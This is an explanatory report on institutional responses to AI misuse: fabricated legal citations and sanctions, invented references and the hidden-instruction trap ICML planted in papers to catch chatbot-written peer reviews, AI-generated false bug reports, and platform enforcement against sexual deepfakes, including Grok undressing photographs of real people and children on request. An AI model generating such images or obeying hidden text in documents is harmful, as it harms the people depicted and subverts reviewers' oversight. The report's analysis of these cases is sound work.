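Universities that gave up on detecting AI use changed their assessments instead. The University of Sydney now divides its assessments into "secure" ones, which staff supervise, and "open" ones, in which students may generally use AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that sales of paper exam booklets had risen over two academic years by more than 30% at Texas A&M University and by 80% at the University of California, Berkeley. Stanford's honor code had long barred teachers from supervising exams, but the faculty voted to end that ban in 2023, and the university then began a pilot of supervised exams. AI was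 not the only cause, because Stanford staff were worried about cheating before chatbots became common.

Supervision makes cheating visible again and spares honest students the risk of being wrongly flagged. But a three-hour exam cannot test whether someone can research and revise a long argument. Supervision also replaces the trust that honour codes depended on with monitoring.

### Fabricated citations in court

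A lawyer who uses a chatbot for research may receive a convincing citation to a case that does not exist. Anyone with access to a legal database can discover this in minutes. The lawyer signs the filing, needs a licence to practise and will probably appear in the same courts again. For all these reasons, fabricated citations look much easier to control than machine-written essays.

The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca* in New York. The lawyers cited at least six invented decisions and, when challenged, submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge fined them and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps this database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material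 invented by AI.

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the entries on 12 October 2026. The database then held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American. The American entries involving lawyers rose as follows:

| Year | US entries involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 10 October | 361 |

The daily rate of cases in 2026 was more than double the 2025 rate, despite publicity and sanctions. Charlotin told NPR (*Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, 2026) that ten cases had recently come from ten different courts in one day.

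These are counts of detected cases, and they could rise even if lawyers were no more careless. In the American Bar Association's surveys, the share of lawyers using AI rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024. Judges and opponents have also learned to look for fakes. No one knows how many filings use AI without errors, so the error rate can't be calculated. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* reports that the courts keep no central record of sanctions, which makes it hard to tell whether larger ones deter misuse.

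Better tools have not solved the problem. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT released up to late 2025. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% in the early versions to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) warns that research tools sold to lawyers make errors too.

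### What the penalties did

Most penalties have been modest. Of the 587 American entries involving a lawyer, Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116, about one in five. Where the database gives a sum of money, the median is $3,000 and the largest, in an Oregon federal case, is about $110,000. Oregon's state Court of Appeals has come close to setting fixed fines. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026) reports that the court fined a Portland lawyer $2,000, at a rate of $500 per fabricated citation. If a court noticed one fake in five, the expected fine would be $100 per fake, less than many lawyers charge for an hour's work. A fixed rate could encourage lawyers to treat the fine as a price, as the Haifa day-care parents did.

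Some courts have gone further. In June 2026 a federal appeals court in the western United States suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, reports that a Mississippi judge removed lawyers on both sides of one case after finding that both had used AI. Several courts have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had admitted the error at once. This is sensible, because an early admission spares the opponent and the judge the work of proving that the material was fake.

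The penalties do seem to stop most of the lawyers who receive them. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn (2025) examined 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found only five lawyers who appeared in more than one. Four appeared twice, and one appeared four times in 30 days, too quickly for the first reprimand to have had much chance to work. Most of the cases were recent, which left little time for lawyers to offend again, and some repeat offences may have gone unnoticed. Still, the growing number of cases seems to come mainly from lawyers caught for the first time. About 90% of the firms involved had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half were one-person practices, where there is often no colleague to check the work.

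People who represent themselves are a useful comparison with lawyers because they face the same judges and commit the same checkable wrong but have no licence to lose. They account for 885 of the American entries, about 1.5 times as many as lawyers. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that the share of federal civil plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before generative AI to 16.94% after. Complaints that showed signs of AI drafting came disproportionately from first-time filers. This fits the idea that people who expect to return to court take more care. But first-time filers also know less about AI's errors and often cannot afford a legal database, so ignorance may matter as much as having no professional future to protect.

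Consultants have no licensing body that could suspend them. Willison (2025) reports that Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a $440,000 report to the Australian government after admitting that it had used AI on the document, which contained errors. The customer's power to withhold money and future work disciplined the firm as a bar association might have disciplined a lawyer.

### Invented references and machine-written reviews in science

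Scientific references are easier to check by computer than legal ones, because public registers list most published papers. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking? (2026)* tried to verify citations generated by language models, but could not check 9% of the legal citations. The share for academic citations was almost a hundred times smaller.

Scientists did not always use this advantage. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells detection software, reported at least 100 invented references in about 50 papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had already accepted. Several reviewers had read each paper, but reviewers judge the argument and seldom look up every reference.

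The penalties have since become heavier. In May 2026 arXiv, the largest server for papers not yet peer reviewed, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear proof that they did not check an AI's output, such as invented references. After the ban, they may post only papers that a reputable journal or conference has accepted. Every author is responsible for the paper, so each has a reason to check the others' work.

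Machine-written peer reviews are harder to prove, since a review may contain nothing false. In 2026 the organisers of ICML, another machine learning conference, hid instructions in the papers they sent out, so that a chatbot given the file would include particular phrases in its review. Some reviewers had agreed not to use AI, and many were reviewing because they had submitted papers themselves. The organisers rejected nearly 500 papers belonging to reviewers who had broken that agreement. The method caught only people who gave the whole file to a chatbot, and the penalty also fell on co-authors who had done nothing wrong. But the organisers could prove a breach that would otherwise have gone unseen, and they controlled whether the offenders' own papers were accepted.

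Journals have sometimes stopped accepting an entire type of submission. *Neurosurgical Review* stopped taking letters and commentaries after receiving a large number that were apparently machine-written, and it retracted more than a hundred items. The ban also shut out honest critics of the journal's papers.

### Floods of reports in open-source projects

Open-source software is free to use and inspect, and volunteers often maintain it. Anyone can report a fault or propose a change. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In 2019 curl began paying rewards for reports of security flaws. By 2025 its small team was receiving many long, confident reports, written with AI, about flaws that did not exist. The share of reports that turned out to be genuine fell from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025.

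Stenberg could prove that a report was false, but it took volunteers hours to check what a sender had produced in minutes. He began banning people who sent such reports and mocking them in public. Bans and mockery have little effect on someone who can open a new account, and the reports kept coming. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

By April, Stenberg was writing that the worthless reports had nearly disappeared and that good ones, also made with AI, were arriving faster than before. Ending the rewards may have driven off people who were sending reports in the hope of money. But AI tools had also become much better at finding real flaws, so the improvement is weak evidence that the rule change worked.

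Other projects restricted who could contribute. In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released Vouch, a system that blocks newcomers from contributing until an established participant vouches for them. Projects can also share lists of people they trust or have banned, much like the diamond exchanges' notices about defaulters. The drawing-tool project tldraw went further and began automatically closing all code contributions from outsiders. Both measures protect maintainers' time but hurt talented beginners who know nobody, and volunteer projects need beginners to replace people who leave.

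### Comparing the settings

| Misuse | Who detects it | How surely | Usual sanction | Does the offender return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying in an exam under an honour code | Classmates | Fairly, though few report friends | Failed course, suspension or expulsion | Usually, unless expelled |
| Machine-written coursework | Lecturers, with software | Poorly, and proof is often weak | Lost marks or a failed course | Usually |
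| Fake citation by a lawyer | Opponent, clerk or judge | Very surely, once someone looks | Fine; sometimes suspension | Yes, and few are caught again |
| Fake citation by a self-represented person | Opponent, clerk or judge | Very surely, once someone looks | Warning, costs or dismissal of the case | Often not |
| Invented reference in a paper | Reviewers, editors, software | Very surely, once someone looks | Rejection, retraction or a ban | Yes, after any ban |
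| Machine-written peer review | Conference organisers | Poorly, unless they set a trap | Rejection of the reviewer's own paper | Usually, at a later conference |
| False bug report | Maintainers | Surely, but at a high cost in time | Ban, no reward | Easily, under a new name |

Local control works best when others can verify the misconduct and the person responsible is named and has to keep dealing with the institution. Verification makes it safe to punish, and punishment matters more to someone who has to return. Teachers can't reliably check whether coursework was machine-written, and people who file false bug reports may be anonymous or never return. Where one of these conditions was missing, institutions did better by creating it, as ICML did with its trap, than by raising the penalty.

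Lawyers are a counter-example. They meet both conditions almost perfectly, yet the number caught has risen every year. One explanation is that false citations can be checked, but nobody is certain to check them. Unlike students who copy in an exam, many of these lawyers did not know that their citations were false. The threat of punishment can make lawyers check their citations only if they suspect an error. The system is therefore good at identifying offenders and seems to keep them from reoffending, but it is poor at preventing first offences.

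Opponents in court are in some ways better placed than classmates to catch an offence, because exposing a fake citation helps them win. According to the ABA Journal, some courts now criticise lawyers who fail to spot fakes in the other side's filings. This check works only if one side reads the cases, and the Mississippi judge could not count on that.

The remaining option is to check filings before anyone relies on them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a Texas proposal to make whoever signs a filing vouch that its citations and quotations are not fabricated, and a similar proposal for California lawyers. But American lawyers were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings, so another promise may add little. Software could test every citation as the court receives it. Liu and colleagues built such a checker on GPT-5, and it caught 84% of the errors they had planted. Its overall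 score implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, so a clerk would still have to look up each case it flagged. It reliably spotted nonexistent cases, but it missed about one in six errors in which a real case did not support the claim. A lawyer who stops inventing cases can still make that mistake.

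## Platform rules with and without a legal duty behind them

Judges can discipline a lawyer over fake citations because they know who he is and will probably see him again. Neither is usually true of the people who repost a sexual deepfake. Once a copy leaves the school or office, the people sharing it may never have met the victim or each other, and often the platform is the only institution with power over all of them. It can delete the image and close an account wherever the user lives. Platform rules are institutional rules, like a school code, but the company writes them for its users, and the victim may not be one. Some platforms have enforced such rules well without any law requiring it, and others have ignored their own.

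### Bans and posted rules on Reddit

Reddit, a discussion site divided into thousands of communities called subreddits, provides the best evidence that a platform can change behaviour by its own decision. In the summer of 2015 it closed several subreddits for harassment and abuse, including one that mocked fat people and one devoted to racism against Black people. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) analysed more than 100 million posts and comments to see what the members did next. More of them than expected stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the subreddits they moved to did not become more hateful. The study covered only Reddit, so it could not show what people who left did on other sites.

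Nathan Matias tested a much milder measure in 2016. He worked with the volunteer moderators of Reddit's science forum, which had 13 million subscribers, many of whom did not know its strict rules on comments. Software posted a notice of the rules at the top of a randomly chosen subset of 2,190 discussions. In discussions with the notice, newcomers were more than eight percentage points more likely to follow the rules, as measured by whether moderators left their comments up, and about 70% more newcomers took part. Such a notice helps people who break a rule because they don't know it. It might stop someone from posting undisclosed AI text, but it is unlikely to stop someone who wants to humiliate a classmate.

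Volunteer moderators have begun to write rules on AI too. Travis Lloyd and colleagues (2025) collected the rules of more than 300,000 subreddits and found that few mentioned AI, though the number that did had more than doubled within a year. Such rules were most common in large communities and in those about art or celebrities, and moderators usually justified them by citing concerns about quality and authenticity.

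Enforcing platform rules takes judgement. Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, studied five subreddits for people recovering from opioid addiction. They had GPT-4, now an old model, answer members' posts, and used another model to check the answers against the communities' norms. About 35% of the answers broke the norm against telling people what to do, and 40% did not fit what the person needed. Other answers followed a norm but could still do harm, for example by reassuring somebody too readily, and a moderator who looks only for forbidden wording would miss them.

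In these communities, members help write the rules and also enforce them, two features that Ostrom found in well-run commons. These features don't prevent harm that the members want. On a forum for swapping sexual deepfakes, the moderators keep the trade running smoothly, and only the company that hosts the forum, or somebody with power over that company, can intervene.

### How X handled the same images under two rules

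X, formerly Twitter, forbids sexual deepfakes, and its policy calls for permanently suspending the original poster of one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested whether X applied this policy. They generated realistic nude images of five fictional women, checked that the images resembled no real person, and posted 50 copies from ten new accounts. Posing as the women, they reported 25 copies under X's nudity policy and 25 as copyright infringement.

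X removed all 25 copies in the copyright group within 25 hours, taking 20.3 hours on average, and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. It removed none of the other 25 copies in three weeks and took no action against the accounts that had posted them.

The difference between 25 removals and 0 is less precise than it looks. X took down every copy of one woman's picture within minutes of each other, so the 25 reports in each group may reflect only five separate decisions. If so, X's true removal rate under its own policy could have been as high as 45%, rather than the 11% or so if the reports were independent. The pictures also drew only about eight views each, and X may act faster on images that spread. Even so, a gap this wide is hard to explain except by the law. A platform that ignores a valid copyright notice risks a lawsuit, but in 2024 no federal law penalised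 X for ignoring a woman who reported a fake nude of herself.

Copyright is a poor substitute for a rule about sexual images. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Law of One's Own*, point out that Congress designed the copyright complaint procedure to protect copyright holders. The copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it, so a victim may have no claim over a fake made from a picture that a friend took of her. X also passes the complaint, including the complainant's name and address, to the person who posted the image, so a woman with a stalker could not safely use the procedure.

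### Nudify apps in stores and adverts

App stores and advertising companies also fall short of their own rules. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, reported that Google's store had 55 apps that could digitally undress people and Apple's had 47, although both companies forbid such apps. Together the apps had about 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, from which the stores take a commission. Many are general image editors, so those totals include much innocent use. Apple removed 28 of the apps after the group identified them, and Google suspended others. The companies acted within days of receiving the list, which suggests that they had not been searching thoroughly themselves.

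Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, bans adverts for nudify apps but has carried thousands of them. In June 2025 it sued a Hong Kong company that it accused of repeatedly evading its advert checks. *Deepfakes on Demand* found that sites that share downloadable image models also have terms of service that appear to prohibit sexual images of people who have not consented, but that the terms have loopholes and the sites do little to enforce them.

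### Grok on X

At the end of December 2025, users of X became able to ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit a photograph in a public reply. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes how users had it edit photographs to undress children and put them in sexualised poses. Making a sexual deepfake and distributing it had until then been separate acts on separate services, according to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), but a single reply on X now did both.

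The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted in 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, and that some 23,000 of these appeared to show children. Vergnolle describes these as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which goes further than the evidence. The group extrapolated from about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Its "sexualised" category also included pictures of people in swimwear, not all of which would be illegal.

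Musk treated the trend as a joke at first. According to Techdirt, he asked Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini and replied "perfect". As criticism grew, X warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. It then restricted Grok's image replies to paying subscribers, which it said would help hold abusers accountable. In mid-January it announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

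The restrictions reduced the problem but did not end it. Fontana and colleagues sampled public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. They found 50,041 in which Grok had made an image that they could still see, and 1,526 of these (3.05%) contained a sexual image that a user had explicitly asked for. Excluding cases in which users seemed to be asking for pictures of themselves lowers the figure to 2.94%. These figures are not comparable with the campaign group's estimate, which counted sexualised images whatever the user had requested, but the drop from that estimate is so large that X's changes probably account for much of it.

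About 81% of the targets appeared to be women, and 86% of the conversations targeted a single person. Nearly a quarter of the targets seemed to be private individuals, but that share is uncertain because the model that sorted targets by public role was right only about half the time.

The 1,526 cases came from only 839 users, and nine accounts produced about a fifth of them, or roughly 34 each. A platform that wanted to enforce its rules could have removed that fifth by suspending the nine accounts. Techdirt reports that police have arrested a number of people for making child sexual abuse material with Grok, in some cases after X had reported them to the national centre that collects such reports. Victims are suing xAI, and in July 2026 xAI sued one of its own users.

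### Regulators and the Grok case

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January 2026 over sexual deepfakes made with Grok. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. The European Commission opened a case the same month under the Digital Services Act, which obliges the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked access to Grok.

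X made its main changes within about three weeks of the trend's start, long before any regulator could reach a decision. Bad publicity, blocked access and the threat of a penalty seem to have worked faster than the legal process. Ofcom was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation in October. In December, Vergnolle was still calling the Commission's case a stress test for European law and asking whether Europe needs more rules or should enforce those it has. An EU ban on nudification tools took effect the same week.

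Ofcom asked X for information on how it handles hate and terrorist content that users report, and X now sends a report each quarter. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), X has become quicker, but Ofcom still has serious concerns about how well it removes illegal material. Comparable figures for sexual deepfakes would be the most direct evidence on whether a legal duty changes what platforms do.

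### The platform duty in the Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish sexual images without consent, and it also imposes a duty on platforms. The duty applies to any website, app or online service that serves the public and either mainly provides a forum for user-created content or regularly publishes intimate images without consent. According to Inside Privacy, it excludes email and internet access providers, and services that mostly offer material they choose themselves, with chat or comments as an extra. The duty does cover messaging and gaming services.

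A valid request has four parts, which Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) lists:

1. the signature of the person in the image, or of somebody authorised to act for her, such as a parent;
2. enough information for the platform to find the image;
3. a short statement that she believes in good faith that it was published without her consent;
4. contact details.

The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. A victim does not need an account to request removal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has enforced the duty since 19 May 2026. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026).

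The table compares this duty with the two routes in the X audit.

| | X's nudity policy | Copyright notice | Take It Down request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The person in the image | The copyright owner | The person in the image or her representative |
| Deadline | None in law | Promptly | 48 hours |
| Copies | At X's discretion | In a pretest, one report removed one copy | Known identical copies |
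| Cost of ignoring a valid report | None in 2024 | A possible lawsuit | Up to $53,088 |
| Protection against false reports | X's own judgement | Damages for knowing falsehoods; the poster can contest removal | Signature and statement of good faith |
| Removed in the audit | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | Not tested |

The duty fixes the main failure the audit exposed, but it works badly in some school cases. A girl has to know where the image is to make a request. At Sixth Ward Middle School, the girls had heard about pictures on Snapchat that they had never seen, so they could not have told the company where to look. The company's time limit also starts only when the request is made. Li and colleagues cite research that online content usually peaks within 30 hours, so most of an image's spread may happen before the deadline.

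Copies are another problem. A platform can find identical files by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from each file's contents. "Perceptual" hashes also match slightly altered copies, but edits can defeat them. The victim has to report a new fake made from the same photograph separately, because it is not a copy. She also has to search other websites herself and start again whenever the image reappears. The audit's lead author, interviewed by Hindi (2026) for *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, thinks the law does not reduce this burden.

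### Enforcement since May 2026

Before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and X, to remind them of the duty. The FTC (2026) also opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or provide no way to make them. On 20 May it sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools, because they gave victims no way to request removal. The letters were not formal findings that anyone had broken the law.

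As the warnings show, the Act requires a nudify service to have a form for requesting the removal of images from its site, but the removal rule does not forbid the service to make them. A company could comply fully with that rule and still charge users to turn photographs of strangers into fake nudes.

Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes a check of the reporting forms at 16 apps and platforms in the week before the deadline. This check can show whether a form exists, but only a test like the X audit, repeated now, could show whether anyone acts on the reports. In the first six months, the FTC does not appear to have published complaint totals or removal rates, or to have sued any platform under the duty. In September it told victims how to report a platform that had missed the deadline, which suggests that it expects some platforms to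 miss it.

A victim cannot sue the platform under the Act, so enforcement depends on the FTC. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigned for years for laws against such images, warned before the Act passed that platforms friendly to the administration might feel free to ignore it. Smaller sites may feel just as free, because an agency with limited staff is likely to start with well-known platforms. Enforcement against foreign services is even harder, as South Korean police have found when requesting data.

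### False requests

Civil liberties groups accept that victims need a quick remedy but fear that people will use this one to remove lawful material. A politician could claim that an embarrassing photograph is an intimate image, and a campaigner could make the same claim about a sex educator's videos. Unlike copyright law, the Act gives the person who posted the image no way to contest its removal. It also protects a platform from liability if it removes lawful material in good faith. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he planned to use the bill for himself, saying that nobody got treated worse online than he did.

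Copyright notices offer some guide to the risk of mistaken or abusive removal requests. Jennifer Urban and colleagues (2016) examined a sample from more than 100 million notices and found that about 4% targeted material that plainly did not match the work in question, and nearly 30% were questionable in some way. The notices came mostly from automated systems that companies use to search for pirated films and music, whereas victims of sexual deepfakes write their requests by hand. But people still misuse copyright notices even though copyright law has stronger safeguards.

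A platform's incentives can be put in numbers. Suppose that keeping a post is worth V to the platform, that the request is valid with probability p, and that the FTC penalises a share e of the valid requests that a platform ignores. A platform that cares only about money removes the post when

p × e × $53,088 > V.

If a post is worth V = $10 to the platform and the FTC penalises every violation, the platform removes any reported post with more than a 1 in 5,300 chance of being a valid case. It would take down nearly everything reported, without reviewing it. If the FTC penalises one violation in 1,000, the expected penalty falls to about $53, and the platform removes a post only when the chance that the case is valid is above 19%. At one in 10,000, the expected penalty is about $5, which is less than the post is worth, so the platform ignores every request.

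The figures are invented, but both common complaints about the Act depend on how strictly it will be enforced, which is unknown. Strict enforcement makes excessive removal more likely, while the duty is worthless if enforcement is lax. Letting posters appeal after the image has been removed would reduce the harm from strict enforcement without slowing the response to victims.

Li, the audit's lead author, told Hindi that legal pressure works where goodwill does not, but that forcing fast removals "risks creating collateral damage". British rules try not to rely on removal requests alone. In September Ofcom (2026) told companies that within weeks they would need systems to limit the spread of deepfakes and other illegal intimate images. Blocking a known image at upload spares the victim from having to find it, but a mistaken match would automatically block lawful pictures.

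### When suppliers cut off a service

Some services exist to make or share sexual deepfakes and have no meaningful rules to enforce. They still need other companies to host their sites, process payments and bring in visitors. Researchers at Indicator, a publication on digital deception, examined 85 nudify websites in 2025 and found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or related services to 62 of them. Together, the 85 sites averaged about 18.5 million visitors a month. A few large suppliers could therefore disrupt many of these sites at once without going to court.

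In 2025 card processors stopped serving the site that hosted most of the deepfake models studied in *Deepfakes on Demand*, and the site turned to cryptocurrency. It had just banned models of real people under pressure from the processors and new laws, but users had saved many of the banned models and uploaded them elsewhere. The ban probably still made the models harder for casual users to find, which matters if most people making deepfakes are curious teenagers rather than committed collectors.

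The fullest evidence concerns the best-known website for sexual deepfakes, which closed on 5 May 2025. Its operators announced that a critical service provider had permanently cut it off. The House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, asked whether the two events together reduced the trade. They tracked three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. They compared each forum's deepfake section with a mix of its other pornographic sections, weighted to match the deepfake section's activity before the events. They took any later gap between the two as their estimate of the effect.

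Activity rose on all three forums:

- One gained an average of 737 posts and 111 newly active contributors a week over its comparison.
- On the second, the section for AI-generated images gained 103 posts a week, while the section for fakes in general did not change significantly.
- The third, a request board on the anonymous site 4chan, gained about 3,300 posts a week, on a board that averaged roughly 10,300.

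Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that users moved and demand did not fall. The closed site had gathered 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors, fewer than the 104,418 posts from 12,151 contributors in the first forum's deepfake section.

Several problems weaken the estimates. Activity on the first forum began to climb in March, before either event, perhaps because of new British rules. 4chan had been offline for 11 days in April, and its result could have arisen by chance about one time in ten. AI tools were also improving quickly, which would have raised activity in deepfake sections but not in the comparison sections, even if no site had closed. The study therefore shows convincingly that the closure did not shrink the trade on these forums, but less convincingly that it made the trade grow.

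It also covers a period when no platform yet had a duty to remove images, so it provides little evidence of how well that duty works. But it does help in interpreting the Reddit study. Reddit banned its deepfakes subreddit in 2018, and about a week later the site that closed in 2025 opened. The ban may have cleaned up Reddit while the trade continued elsewhere. A platform can reasonably count that as success, even though it doesn't help a woman whose picture is on the new site.

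Bans still help when users move to other sites. A group loses some members each time it moves, and a classmate is less likely to come across an image on an obscure forum than on X or Snapchat. The effort of finding a new site may also deter someone acting on impulse.

The people who make requests on such forums are also easier to reach than the forums themselves. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board and classed 86% as requests for sexual deepfakes. Most seemed to concern private individuals, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates. The forum is anonymous and hard to regulate, but a man who uses it to request a deepfake of a colleague shares a workplace with her.
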